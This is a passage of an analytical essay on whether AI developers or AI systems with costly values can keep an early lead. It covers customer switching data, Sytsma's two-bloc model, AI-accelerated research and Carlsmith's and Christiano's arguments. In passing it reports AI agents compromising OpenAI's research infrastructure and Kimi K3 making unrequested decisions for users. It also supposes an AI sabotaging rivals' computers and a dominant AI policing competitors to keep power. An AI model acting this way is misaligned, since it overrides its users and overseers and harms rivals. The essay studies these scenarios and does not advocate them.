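In the model by Xu and colleagues, customers learn, and each could be locked in even if the developer had no other customers. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, consider learning by the developer. A better model attracts more use, which produces more data, which improves the model again. But data loses value over time as the questions people ask change. The outcome depends on how quickly developers turn use into helpful data compared with how quickly that data becomes outdated.

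In a simulation of four developers over twenty years, one begins with 10 percent more data than the others. If the ratio of data gain to data loss is below about 1.5, the lead fades and the four share the market equally. Above that threshold, the lead grows until one developer has nearly the whole market. The urn models have a similar threshold.

The simulation can't show whether the real market is above or below the threshold. Zhang and Zhang use a ratio of 1.2 as their standard case and justify it only by saying that it lies below the threshold. Predicting whether firms will share the market or one will monopolize it would require better evidence on how fast usage data improves models and how fast that data ages.

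Their other experiments suggest that an early lead gives little protection without continued spending. When one of the four developers raised its research spending by half, it took nearly the whole market within five years. When a leader stopped research altogether, its share fell from 25 percent to almost nothing within three years. The decline is more believable than its speed, because Zhang and Zhang also report that the share shrank by about 23 percent a year, which would leave roughly half of it after three years. A developer that paid for its values out of its research budget would be in more danger than one that paid for them out of shareholder distributions.

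### How business customers behave

The best public evidence on switching comes from programming interfaces, through which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. On OpenRouter, a customer can often switch models by changing a name in a line of code. But OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers also use it disproportionately for programming and role-play.

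Demirer and colleagues find that the most-used model there usually holds first place for only a few months. None of the ten leading models in December 2025 existed that February. Among developers, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year.

However, users who switch models don't always switch suppliers. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, but use of competing models showed no obvious change. Most of the switching seems to have happened within Anthropic's own range, much as Microsoft's customers moved from DOS to Windows.

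Some customers also kept choosing a more expensive model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet customers used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities the test didn't measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for only a few weeks, at first in a version with strict usage limits, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long the preference lasted.

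How common multihoming (using more than one model) appears to be depends on whom one counts. Fradkin found that popular coding applications such as Cline and Roo Code sent requests to many different models, but these applications serve many people, each of whom may prefer a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses more detailed OpenRouter records up to April 2026, reports that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month.

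Companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud show a similar pattern. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those companies still used a single model for over 90 percent of their work, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure then came from OpenAI, so companies that used two models often still relied on one developer.

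Trying a second model costs little and gives a company a tested alternative. Even a company that sends 95 percent of its work to one developer may therefore be easy for a rival to win over.

Retention figures show that most customers leave a model quickly, but about 40 percent of those who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using the same model in the fifth month. People who started later left sooner. *State of AI* suggests that the early users stayed because the model was the first that could do a job they needed, and they had built their systems around it. Early users may also differ from later ones in other ways, such as being more serious customers from the start. Because the figures track individual models, a customer who moves to the same developer's next version counts as having left.

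Prices matter, but less than one might expect given how easy it is to switch. Using daily differences between companies that serve the same open model, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a supplier whose price is 10 percent higher handles about 10 percent less traffic. If customers cared only about price, that supplier would lose nearly all its traffic. The estimate partly reflects OpenRouter's own software, which can choose a supplier automatically, and it covers only short-term responses. It still suggests that a small overhead would reduce a supplier's business without eliminating it immediately.

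### The move to cheaper open models

Users on OpenRouter did not move steadily to cheaper models in 2025, even though open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. Open models' share of traffic rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for coding.

In 2026 the change was much larger. Taboga estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter for the closed models of four American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

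| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four developers' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers lost most of their share in six months, even though use of their closed models nearly tripled, because they won only about 17 percent of the added traffic. These totals don't show whether individual customers moved, but they are consistent with most existing work staying put and new work going to other models. Betamax lost its early lead in much the same way.

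Token shares exaggerate the financial loss. A study that Taboga cites found that average prices in mid-2025 were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still applied in July 2026 and all other traffic went to open models, the four developers would have received about 70 percent of the spending with 23 percent of the tokens. A costly developer might therefore lose most of the routine work but keep the customers who pay the most.

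Customers may switch providers for large savings even when they have a lot to reorganise. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. For a company like Lindy, rewriting prompts and repeating tests costs little compared with the token bill.

Other customers, such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, often require records of how a supplier handles data and a company they can hold legally responsible. Taboga adds that Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. An American company that hosts a Chinese model on its own computers can address part of this concern, but the model may still behave in unwanted ways. Moonshot has acknowledged that Kimi K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. Customers may well pay extra for a more careful model, and to the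 extent that they do, its carefulness is a selling point rather than a value overhead.

The price difference is also smaller near the top of the market. In July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third on its index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the full index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 produced text at less than half the speed of either competitor. A customer who needed one of the most capable models would have saved less by choosing Kimi K3 than the comparison of average prices implies, and would have waited longer for results.

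### Which customers are hardest to move?

The market for programming interfaces looks the least locked in, especially for simple jobs such as translation. Customers can test a rival on a small part of their work, and other people's choices hardly affect the result. Any protection incumbents have comes mainly from switching costs, and new versions of a model regularly reduce it.

Suppose a company could save $2,000 a month by switching from a developer with a value overhead to a rival, but would have to spend $15,000 on new prompts and tests. It would recover that money in seven and a half months. But if the developer is about to replace its model, and adapting to the new version would cost $12,000, switching costs only $3,000 more than staying, and the company recovers the difference in six weeks. Frequent releases therefore give rivals frequent chances to win customers, unless the developer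 makes its own new versions much easier to adopt than rivals' models.

Coding agents and company-wide assistants are harder to replace because their users have set permissions, connected them to internal systems and built routines around them. Taboga notes that customers at this level usually buy a complete service, of which the model is only one part. An open model with equal test scores is therefore only a partial substitute. The developer can also absorb an overhead more easily in a subscription price than in a published price per token.

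Personal agents are probably the hardest AI systems for users to leave. Such an agent may read a person's email, manage a calendar and make purchases, so it needs passwords or permissions for many accounts and a record of the person's preferences. Suppose a rival without the incumbent's overhead would save the user $2 a month, but setting it up would take two hours, which the user values at $50 in total. The user would need 25 months to recover the $50, and many people would never switch. An incumbent could therefore keep these users for years despite an overhead that would quickly drive away a large business customer.

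But this is mostly a switching cost. It gives new users no reason to choose the older agent, and a rival given access to the same email and files could rebuild much of the memory. A network effect would arise if one company's agents worked better with each other than with other companies' agents. The evidence is weakest for this group. Fradkin points out that OpenRouter has no data on people who use assistants through the assistants' own applications, such as ChatGPT. The argument for lock-in among personal agents is therefore based mainly on how the agents work and on what people did with their default search engines.

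## Could a lead in AI research sustain itself?

A developer might also keep its lead without keeping its users. If AI systems do AI research, better systems speed up the research, which produces even better systems. This feedback depends on chips, electricity and money rather than on customers' habits or software that other people write, so a developer without loyal customers would need patient investors.

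Whether the feedback grows or dies away depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before it. Suppose a laboratory's AI finds a way to make the next model 10 percent better than planned. If each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large, the gains of 10, 8, 6.4 percentage points and so on shrink toward zero and add up to 50. If each gain is 1.1 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something else runs short. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, which lowers the ratio.

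Even strong feedback may not help a leader pull away, because its rivals can use AI in their research too. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart and AI capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes it four times as capable. A head start therefore gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, for as long as that progress lasts.

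### How rivals catch up

The laboratory that discovers a method has to try many that fail, while a follower only needs to learn which one worked. It may find out from a published paper, a leak or a researcher it hires. Stealing the leader's model weights would give the follower the current model at once, but not the skill to build the next one. Distilling a copy from the leader's outputs has the same limitation.

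Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge of its methods would help its rivals. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI speeds up the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed that evidence as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

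Diminishing returns help followers as well. If each new improvement takes the leader more work than the last, a follower that copies the earlier ones can move faster than the leader.

### A model of two economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models a contest between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead faster than the follower can close it by any feasible policy. The term adapts "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 for a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Sytsma's version concerns only resources, and a bloc could have such an advantage without intending to dominate others.

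The model follows three gaps between the blocs. T is the gap in technology, or how good their AI is. D is the gap in deployment, or how much of the economy's work AI does. H is the gap in the hardware available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.5 means a lead of 65 percent. Once any initial advantage has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

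change in T = λT·T + β·min(D, H)

change in D = λD·D + ρ·T − τ·(D − H)

change in H = λH·H + μ·Y

The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, that is, when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows. If investment responds quickly, the gap in income per person, Y, equals T + D when hardware is plentiful and T + H when it is scarce.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
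|---|---|---|
| λT | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λH | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
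| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

When λT is negative, imitation and the spread of knowledge close the technology gap. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. When λT is positive, the gap widens on its own, as it would if the leader's better AI did enough of the research to outweigh imitation.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink to zero only if

λT + λD < 0 and λT·λD > β·ρ.

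The first condition requires the two gaps to close on balance when each acts alone. The second requires that tendency to be stronger than the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology increases use. So a lead can grow even if knowledge spreads and AI does no research. For example, if λT and λD are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.5, then λTλD is 0.04 and βρ is 0.25, and the leader's advantage eventually grows by about 30 percent a year.

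Scarce hardware weakens that loop, because the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run. The conditions become

λT + λH + μ < 0 and λT·(λH + μ) > β·μ.

Sytsma also requires τ to be greater than λD, which is true throughout the ranges. With λT and λH at −0.2, μ at 0.05 and β at 0.5, the left side of the second condition is 0.03 and the right side is 0.025. The gaps now close, but they take about 46 years to halve. If β were above 0.6, they would grow. The leader's higher income would buy more hardware, which would let it learn and earn more. A shortage that slows the leader can therefore also keep the follower behind.

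Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful, it doesn't change whether the gaps close. If hardware is scarce, the second condition above still has to hold, along with others that involve the speed of investment.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 years, drawing each coefficient at random from its range. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Over all the runs:

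| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gaps tend to close | 21% |
| Gaps tend to widen, but income gap is below a hundredfold after 20 years | 28% |
| Income gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years | 51% |

A longer initial advantage made extreme outcomes more common. With quick investment, 46 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap when the leader started three months ahead, and 62 percent did when it started two years ahead. But the share of runs in which gaps tended to close stayed between 20 and 24 percent, because a head start changes the size of a gap but not the feedback acting on it. In the middle group, the leader's income averaged only about 30 percent higher after 20 years, so feedback that favours the leader may take a long time to matter.

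Technology was self-reinforcing (λT was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached that gap through investment in hardware and two through the loop between use and technology.

These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities of real events. A positive λT always widens the gaps in this model, and five-eighths of the range for λT is positive, so no more than 37.5 percent of the runs could be expected to converge, whatever the other coefficients were. Random draws would give about 2,500 runs with a positive λT, of which 1,942, or roughly 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so did. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI research is self-reinforcing after allowing for imitation.

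The upper limit for λT comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's work on a possible "software intelligence explosion". They estimate that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling the available computation every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that fully automating the research could make progress three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes a fourfold speed-up, a quarter of which stays with the leader, and counts half of software progress as relevant. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

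The calculation gives the extra growth of a leader that has automated its research over a follower that hasn't, regardless of the technology gap between them. But the model multiplies λT by that gap, T, so the two agree only when T is 1, which means the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For smaller leads, a λT of 0.5 understates the advantage Sytsma set out to represent. Once the follower automates its research too, the same figure could greatly overstate it.

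A lead based on self-reinforcing technology was also much harder to undo. In further simulations, the follower took measures such as restricting the leader's access to chips once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of cases with it.

Sytsma's blocs are whole economies in which AI can do any work that people do, and nobody loses control of it. By contrast, two AI companies in the same city can hire each other's staff, buy from the same chipmaker and raise money from the same investors, so gaps between them should close faster than gaps between hostile blocs. A company's hardware should also be less limited by its own income than a bloc's is.

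### A leader with a constant drag

Sytsma's model has no value overhead, but a simple extension with a single gap can include one. Suppose a laboratory's values slow its research by a constant amount, c, each year:

growth of the gap = L × gap − c.

L combines all the feedback that widens the gap and all the imitation that closes it. The gap is again a logarithm. If L is positive, the lead survives only if it is larger than c/L. With c at 0.05, this gives:

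| L | Lead needed to survive | What happens to a 20% lead |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | No lead is enough | Gone in about 3 years |
| 0 | No lead is enough | Gone in about 3.6 years |
| 0.1 | 65% | Gone in about 4.5 years |
| 0.2 | 28% | Gone in about 6.5 years |
| 0.5 | 11% | Grows |

At an L of −0.14, even a 65 percent lead disappears in about six years. The former leader then falls to about 70 percent of its rival's level but no further, because it can now imitate the rival, which offsets the drag.

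Positive feedback removes that floor and, as in the growth law with p above 1, makes a laboratory lose faster if its lead is too small. At an L of 0.5, a 5 percent lead disappears in 16 months, and after five years the laboratory is at 59 percent of its rival's level. At an L of −0.14, it would still be at 86 percent.

A drag of 0.05 is small. If AI software improves as fast as Eth and Davidson estimate, a laboratory that stopped all its research for two weeks every year would fall behind by about that amount. OpenAI had a similar interruption in 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

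OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks of progress when it restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons in August, because other research continued. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. Some of the precautions may also have been worth the lost progress to OpenAI because they protected its own systems, and that part of the loss would not count as a value overhead.

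The drag will probably grow if research speeds up, because a two-week interruption loses twice as much progress when progress is twice as fast. Automation could therefore raise both L and c, and a lead is safer only if L rises proportionally more than c.

### One leader or many?

Some writers think a dominant leader could emerge from gradual progress as well as from the sudden leap in capability often associated with Bostrom's scenario. Sytsma cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that continuous progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, and Davidson's 2025 argument that a country could come to dominate simply by growing faster than others. In the earlier example, a six-month lead meant four times the capability, which shows why gradual progress might be enough.

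The argument that many AIs will keep competing depends largely on timing. If a laboratory needs four months to train each new model, a leader six months ahead can complete only one round of improvement before its closest rival reaches the point where the leader started. New data centres and power stations take longer, and better software can't shorten their construction to a few days. To sustain its lead, the laboratory would therefore need large gains from each round or much shorter rounds.

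Followers can also pool their research. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of the world's AI research capacity and three rivals have 20 percent each. The leader has more capacity than any one rival, but the three have 60 percent between them if they share their results. Rivals that can see a lead growing have good reason to share, although companies and governments often fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit.

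These arguments are weaker if AI systems can improve without lengthy retraining, for example by learning as they work or by rewriting the software around them. They also assume that the contest stays peaceful. A system with a brief but large lead might sabotage its rivals' computers, which would stop them from catching up by imitation. A timetable based on today's training methods therefore gives some reason to doubt that one leader will pull away, but doesn't rule it out.

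### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

AI agents now do a lot of research work, mostly under human direction. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Yet very little of their work was high-level planning, and people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

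Success rates rose quickly during the year. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's figures for tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Improvements in the models may not explain all of the increase, because researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Success still varies a lot by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

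At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, on a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. The work AI can't do therefore limits the speed-up until very little of that work is left. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks and the supply of computing power to become the main bottlenecks.

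METR tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is substantial, but it comes from well-specified tasks, and the study had no control group.

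Ordinary research is messier than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the length of task that models should complete 80 percent of the time, as extrapolated from benchmarks, and compares it with data from inside two companies. The extrapolated length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This suggests that agents are further from replacing researchers than their benchmark scores imply, though it doesn't contradict METR's finding of faster progress.

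Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

### Is any laboratory pulling away?

Faster research at one laboratory widens its lead only if its rivals don't speed up as much. METR estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for models from all developers. The difference could reflect a growing lead, but METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

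Past leads have been short. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, whose highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 2 points at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini by 2.4 points 16 days later. At the average pace, these margins equaled about seven and nine weeks of progress, and both were within the index's margin of error. These changes of leader came before agents did much of the research, so they show how quickly rivals caught up without this feedback.

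More recent evidence is mixed. The high ranking of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that followers were still close to the best public models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue, so OpenAI's early commercial lead did not last. But public models may not show the true gap, since laboratories can use their best models internally first, as The Rundown AI points out. Rivals cannot distill the outputs of a model kept inside the company, though such a model also earns nothing from customers.

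Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, which could help outsiders compare the two companies. OpenAI released its record in November, and Kaplan (2026) added Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It therefore leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a laboratory could gain a large lead there that these figures wouldn't show.

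A lasting lead depends mostly on how much faster a laboratory's research goes when its AI is better than its rival's. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly follow one company over time, so they don't measure this, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect would need to be. Suppose software capability doubles every six months, and imitation alone would halve a gap in five years. An AI that is 10 percent better than the rival's then needs to speed up research by only about 1 percent to keep the gap from closing. If imitation would halve the gap in six months, the required speedup is over 9 percent. The quick changes of leadership in 2025 suggest that the second case is closer to how laboratories have competed so far.

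## Could an AI system with costly values keep an early position?

Better engineering can reduce some of the overhead that slows a leading laboratory, but not the part that comes from what its AI values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the two in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. People who work on AI safety often speak of an "alignment tax", the extra cost of getting an AI to pursue the values its developer intends. Carlsmith points out that the values themselves can also put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that refuses to lie may lose a negotiation to one that lies, even if making the first AI honest cost nothing.

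Carlsmith also separates values from labour. When parents hire a guard for their children, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He expects AI to outcompete people at almost every job eventually, but human values could still compete if AI systems worked on people's behalf. That would depend on whether an AI working for costly values can keep up with an equally capable one working for less costly values.

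### What safety measures have cost

Most published measurements concern safeguards that developers add to a model. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, and the system refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later Anthropic reported that a redesigned version added about 1 percent to computation and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. If computation makes up half the cost of a service, the cost disadvantage fell from about 12 percent to half a percent.

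Safeguards can also delay development. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in 2026 set back its work on new models, and no reduction in running costs would have made up the lost time.

These costs don't come from final values, meaning the things a system pursues for their own sake, because Anthropic could put the same classifiers around a model that cared only about profit. Even if a perfect classifier never refused a harmless request, the company would still lose customers who wanted help with a weapon. That loss is probably tiny, because few paying customers want such help. It would be much larger for an AI that refused common and profitable work, such as writing misleading advertisements.

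### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a condition under which good values would carry no lasting disadvantage. The condition is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later what to use it for. For example, if people control 99 percent of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1 percent, the people could act as 99 groups, each copying the AI's strategy, and expect to keep their 99 percent.

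In the growth law, this is the case where all competitors grow exponentially at the same rate. Their early shares then last indefinitely, even without increasing returns.

Christiano accepts that an AI which cares more about the distant future may gain a one-time advantage, since people use some of their resources for the present. A repeated disadvantage is much worse than a one-time loss. Suppose a system with costly values has 60 percent of all resources and its rival has 40 percent. If the system with costly values loses a fifth of its resources once, it still has about 55 percent of what remains. If it grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the rival, its share falls to about 36 percent in a century and keeps falling.

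The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that people could copy a hostile AI's strategy so well, because people misjudge their own goals and an AI that defers to them will act on their mistakes. They may also fail to understand a complicated strategy that a hostile AI would carry out. Christiano replied that people could ask their AI to acquire flexible influence and leave them in control of it, without choosing the strategy themselves. But he also worried that people would hand resources to an AI with other values because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If people keep making such mistakes, the disadvantage will recur.

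Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His hardest case is a "locust-like" system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He contrasts it with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants to make as many paperclips as it can. A paperclip maximizer and a humane civilisation would both gain from an agreement not to waste resources in a race through space, because both want resources left over at the end. A locust-like system would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. No agreement could stop it, because it prefers the wasteful race.

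A head start would delay such a rival. Suppose a humane civilisation leaves its home galaxy a million years before a locust-like one that travels 1 percent faster. The locusts catch up after about 100 million years and reach every more distant galaxy first. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 percent likely that defenders have the advantage in space, and therefore estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith distrusts confident claims about space warfare. Even if defenders do have the advantage, the slower civilisation would keep only the galaxies it had already reached.

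Carlsmith lists other values that could be a disadvantage, such as a refusal to cheat, a duty to protect frail humans, or a habit of reflecting before acting. He admits his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose the worst competitor from all possible value systems. A real incumbent faces only the rivals that someone builds or that some process of selection produces, and their values may put them at a disadvantage too.

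### Does competition favour capability itself?

The 2026 online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a reason to expect rivals that pursue capability for its own sake. It argues against a common use of the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky defines in *Orthogonality Thesis* as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. A stronger version adds that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal.

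According to the essay, a brilliant AI could want nothing but paperclips, but it probably wouldn't last in competition. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. It would have to go on wanting paperclips after learning that an accident of training had given it that goal. It would also have to reject changes to itself that made its motives more adaptable. All this takes computation, most of which a rival could avoid if it wanted intelligence and resources for their own sake. Competition should therefore gradually favour the rival.

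A common reply is that the paperclip maximizer can do science and gather computing power now and make paperclips later. But according to the essay, competition also tests whether an AI's motives hold up through repeated changes in its design and its understanding of the world.

The essay doesn't estimate the cost of keeping a fixed goal. Much depends on whether that cost grows with the system. Suppose that keeping the goal's definition up to date takes $10 million of computation a year. That is 10% of a $100 million budget but only 0.01% of a $100 billion budget, so it would be a negligible expense for a large incumbent. By contrast, the coding assistant that checks every program for harm to outsiders uses 10% more computation however large its developer becomes. Values that add a cost to every action may therefore be in more danger than a narrow goal.

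A fixed goal can save computation. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the ability to design an AI for any goal from a single AI's ability to switch goals while it runs. An AI that can switch must keep information its current goal doesn't require. Developers often accept a less flexible system because it needs less computation. A narrow specialist might therefore be the leaner rival where its task changes slowly, though a flexible system should do better where conditions change quickly.

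Competition also doesn't always favour the more intelligent agent. One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* noted that ants are extremely successful because they suit their surroundings. Large numbers of simple AI agents that change quickly might similarly outcompete a few very intelligent ones. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with people to control the future. But an agent that is cheaper to run can take an incumbent's work without trying to control anything.

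The essay also offers human history as evidence. Evolution gave people a drive to explore the next valley, and intelligence extended that drive to mapping the early universe. This is good evidence that intelligence can broaden a goal, but weaker evidence that goals move towards whatever competes best, since people have also used intelligence to invent birth control and build monasteries, as the essay mentions.

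Several commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones competition produces. If so, the selection argument could be correct without refuting the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the other side, arguing that some writers defend the modest claim about possible minds, then reason as if intelligence and motives were almost unrelated in practice, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the modest claim implies. Both criticisms seem fair. The thesis implies that someone could build a capable AI with costly values, but gives no reason to think the AI would keep an early lead.

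Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis falls between independence and convergence. She argues that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay fixed. An agent expresses its values in concepts that change as it learns. For example, an AI that valued carrying out a patient's wishes would have to decide what those wishes were once the patient's own AI assistant had begun to answer for her. Understanding the situation better could change what the AI did without making it want power.

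Taylor's view is more plausible than full convergence, because even perfect reasoning doesn't seem to settle what an agent should ultimately want. On her view, an early system could also lose its original values without facing any rival, a danger the competitive argument doesn't cover. However, her argument is informal and doesn't establish how fast such changes happen. Researchers have not found a satisfactory general method for carrying values over to new concepts, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

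### A goal that has to win only once

The 2026 essay treats lock-in as the strongest objection to its view. An AI with a narrow goal might become powerful so quickly that it could disable all its rivals, and it would then not have to compete again. The essay replies that such a system would still need intelligence to keep its position, because it would face hard work such as repairing itself, watching for new threats and controlling its own descendants.

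This reply shows that dominance takes effort, but not that a costly goal would end it. A dominant paperclip maximizer would have a strong reason to think hard about threats, because losing control would mean fewer paperclips. Suppose a dominant system has an income of 100 units a year and spends 60 on maintenance and defence. It can spend the other 40 on its values for as long as those figures hold. If it spends more than 40 on them, it will decline even without a rival. If it spends less, that spending can end its dominance only if some rival can still grow.

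Suppose the dominant system's overhead lets small rivals grow five percentage points a year faster than it does. A rival with a millionth of its resources would catch up in about 276 years. But if the dominant system destroys or confiscates 6 percent of its rivals' resources each year, they fall further behind. To stay dominant, it has to remove rivals' resources at a higher rate than their growth advantage, so values with more overhead require more policing.

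The policing also has to keep working. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, it has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The hardest threats to police may come from inside the system. A dominant AI can disable outside competitors, but it needs its own subsystems and successors, and one of them might grow faster by dropping the costly values. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't care what their successors value can avoid spending resources on controlling them.

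Carlsmith warns that preventing competition could lead to tyranny or stagnation. An AI that valued other people's freedom might therefore refuse to do this kind of policing, even though it would keep the AI dominant.

The essay concedes that its argument would be "much less comforting" if one system fixed a narrow goal before competition could act on it. A leader that still has strong rivals is in a weaker position, because its values slow it down and can eventually eliminate its lead.

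### Company, product, model or self-directed system?

An early position may belong to a company, a product, a model, or an AI system that controls what replaces it. Its values could disappear in a different way in each case:

| Holder of the position | What keeps it there | How its costly values could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Customers, capital, chips and staff | Managers choose a cheaper model |
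| Product, such as a personal assistant | Users' habits, stored data and links to other software | The company changes the model inside it |
| Model | Users' experience with its particular behaviour | The company retrains or retires it |
| System that controls its successors | Its control over money, computers and training | A successor turns out differently, or the system changes its mind |

Companies and products are best protected from rivals, but a company can easily replace the model with the costly values. The users who moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stayed with Anthropic would probably have done the same if the new model had lacked a costly value they never noticed in the old one.

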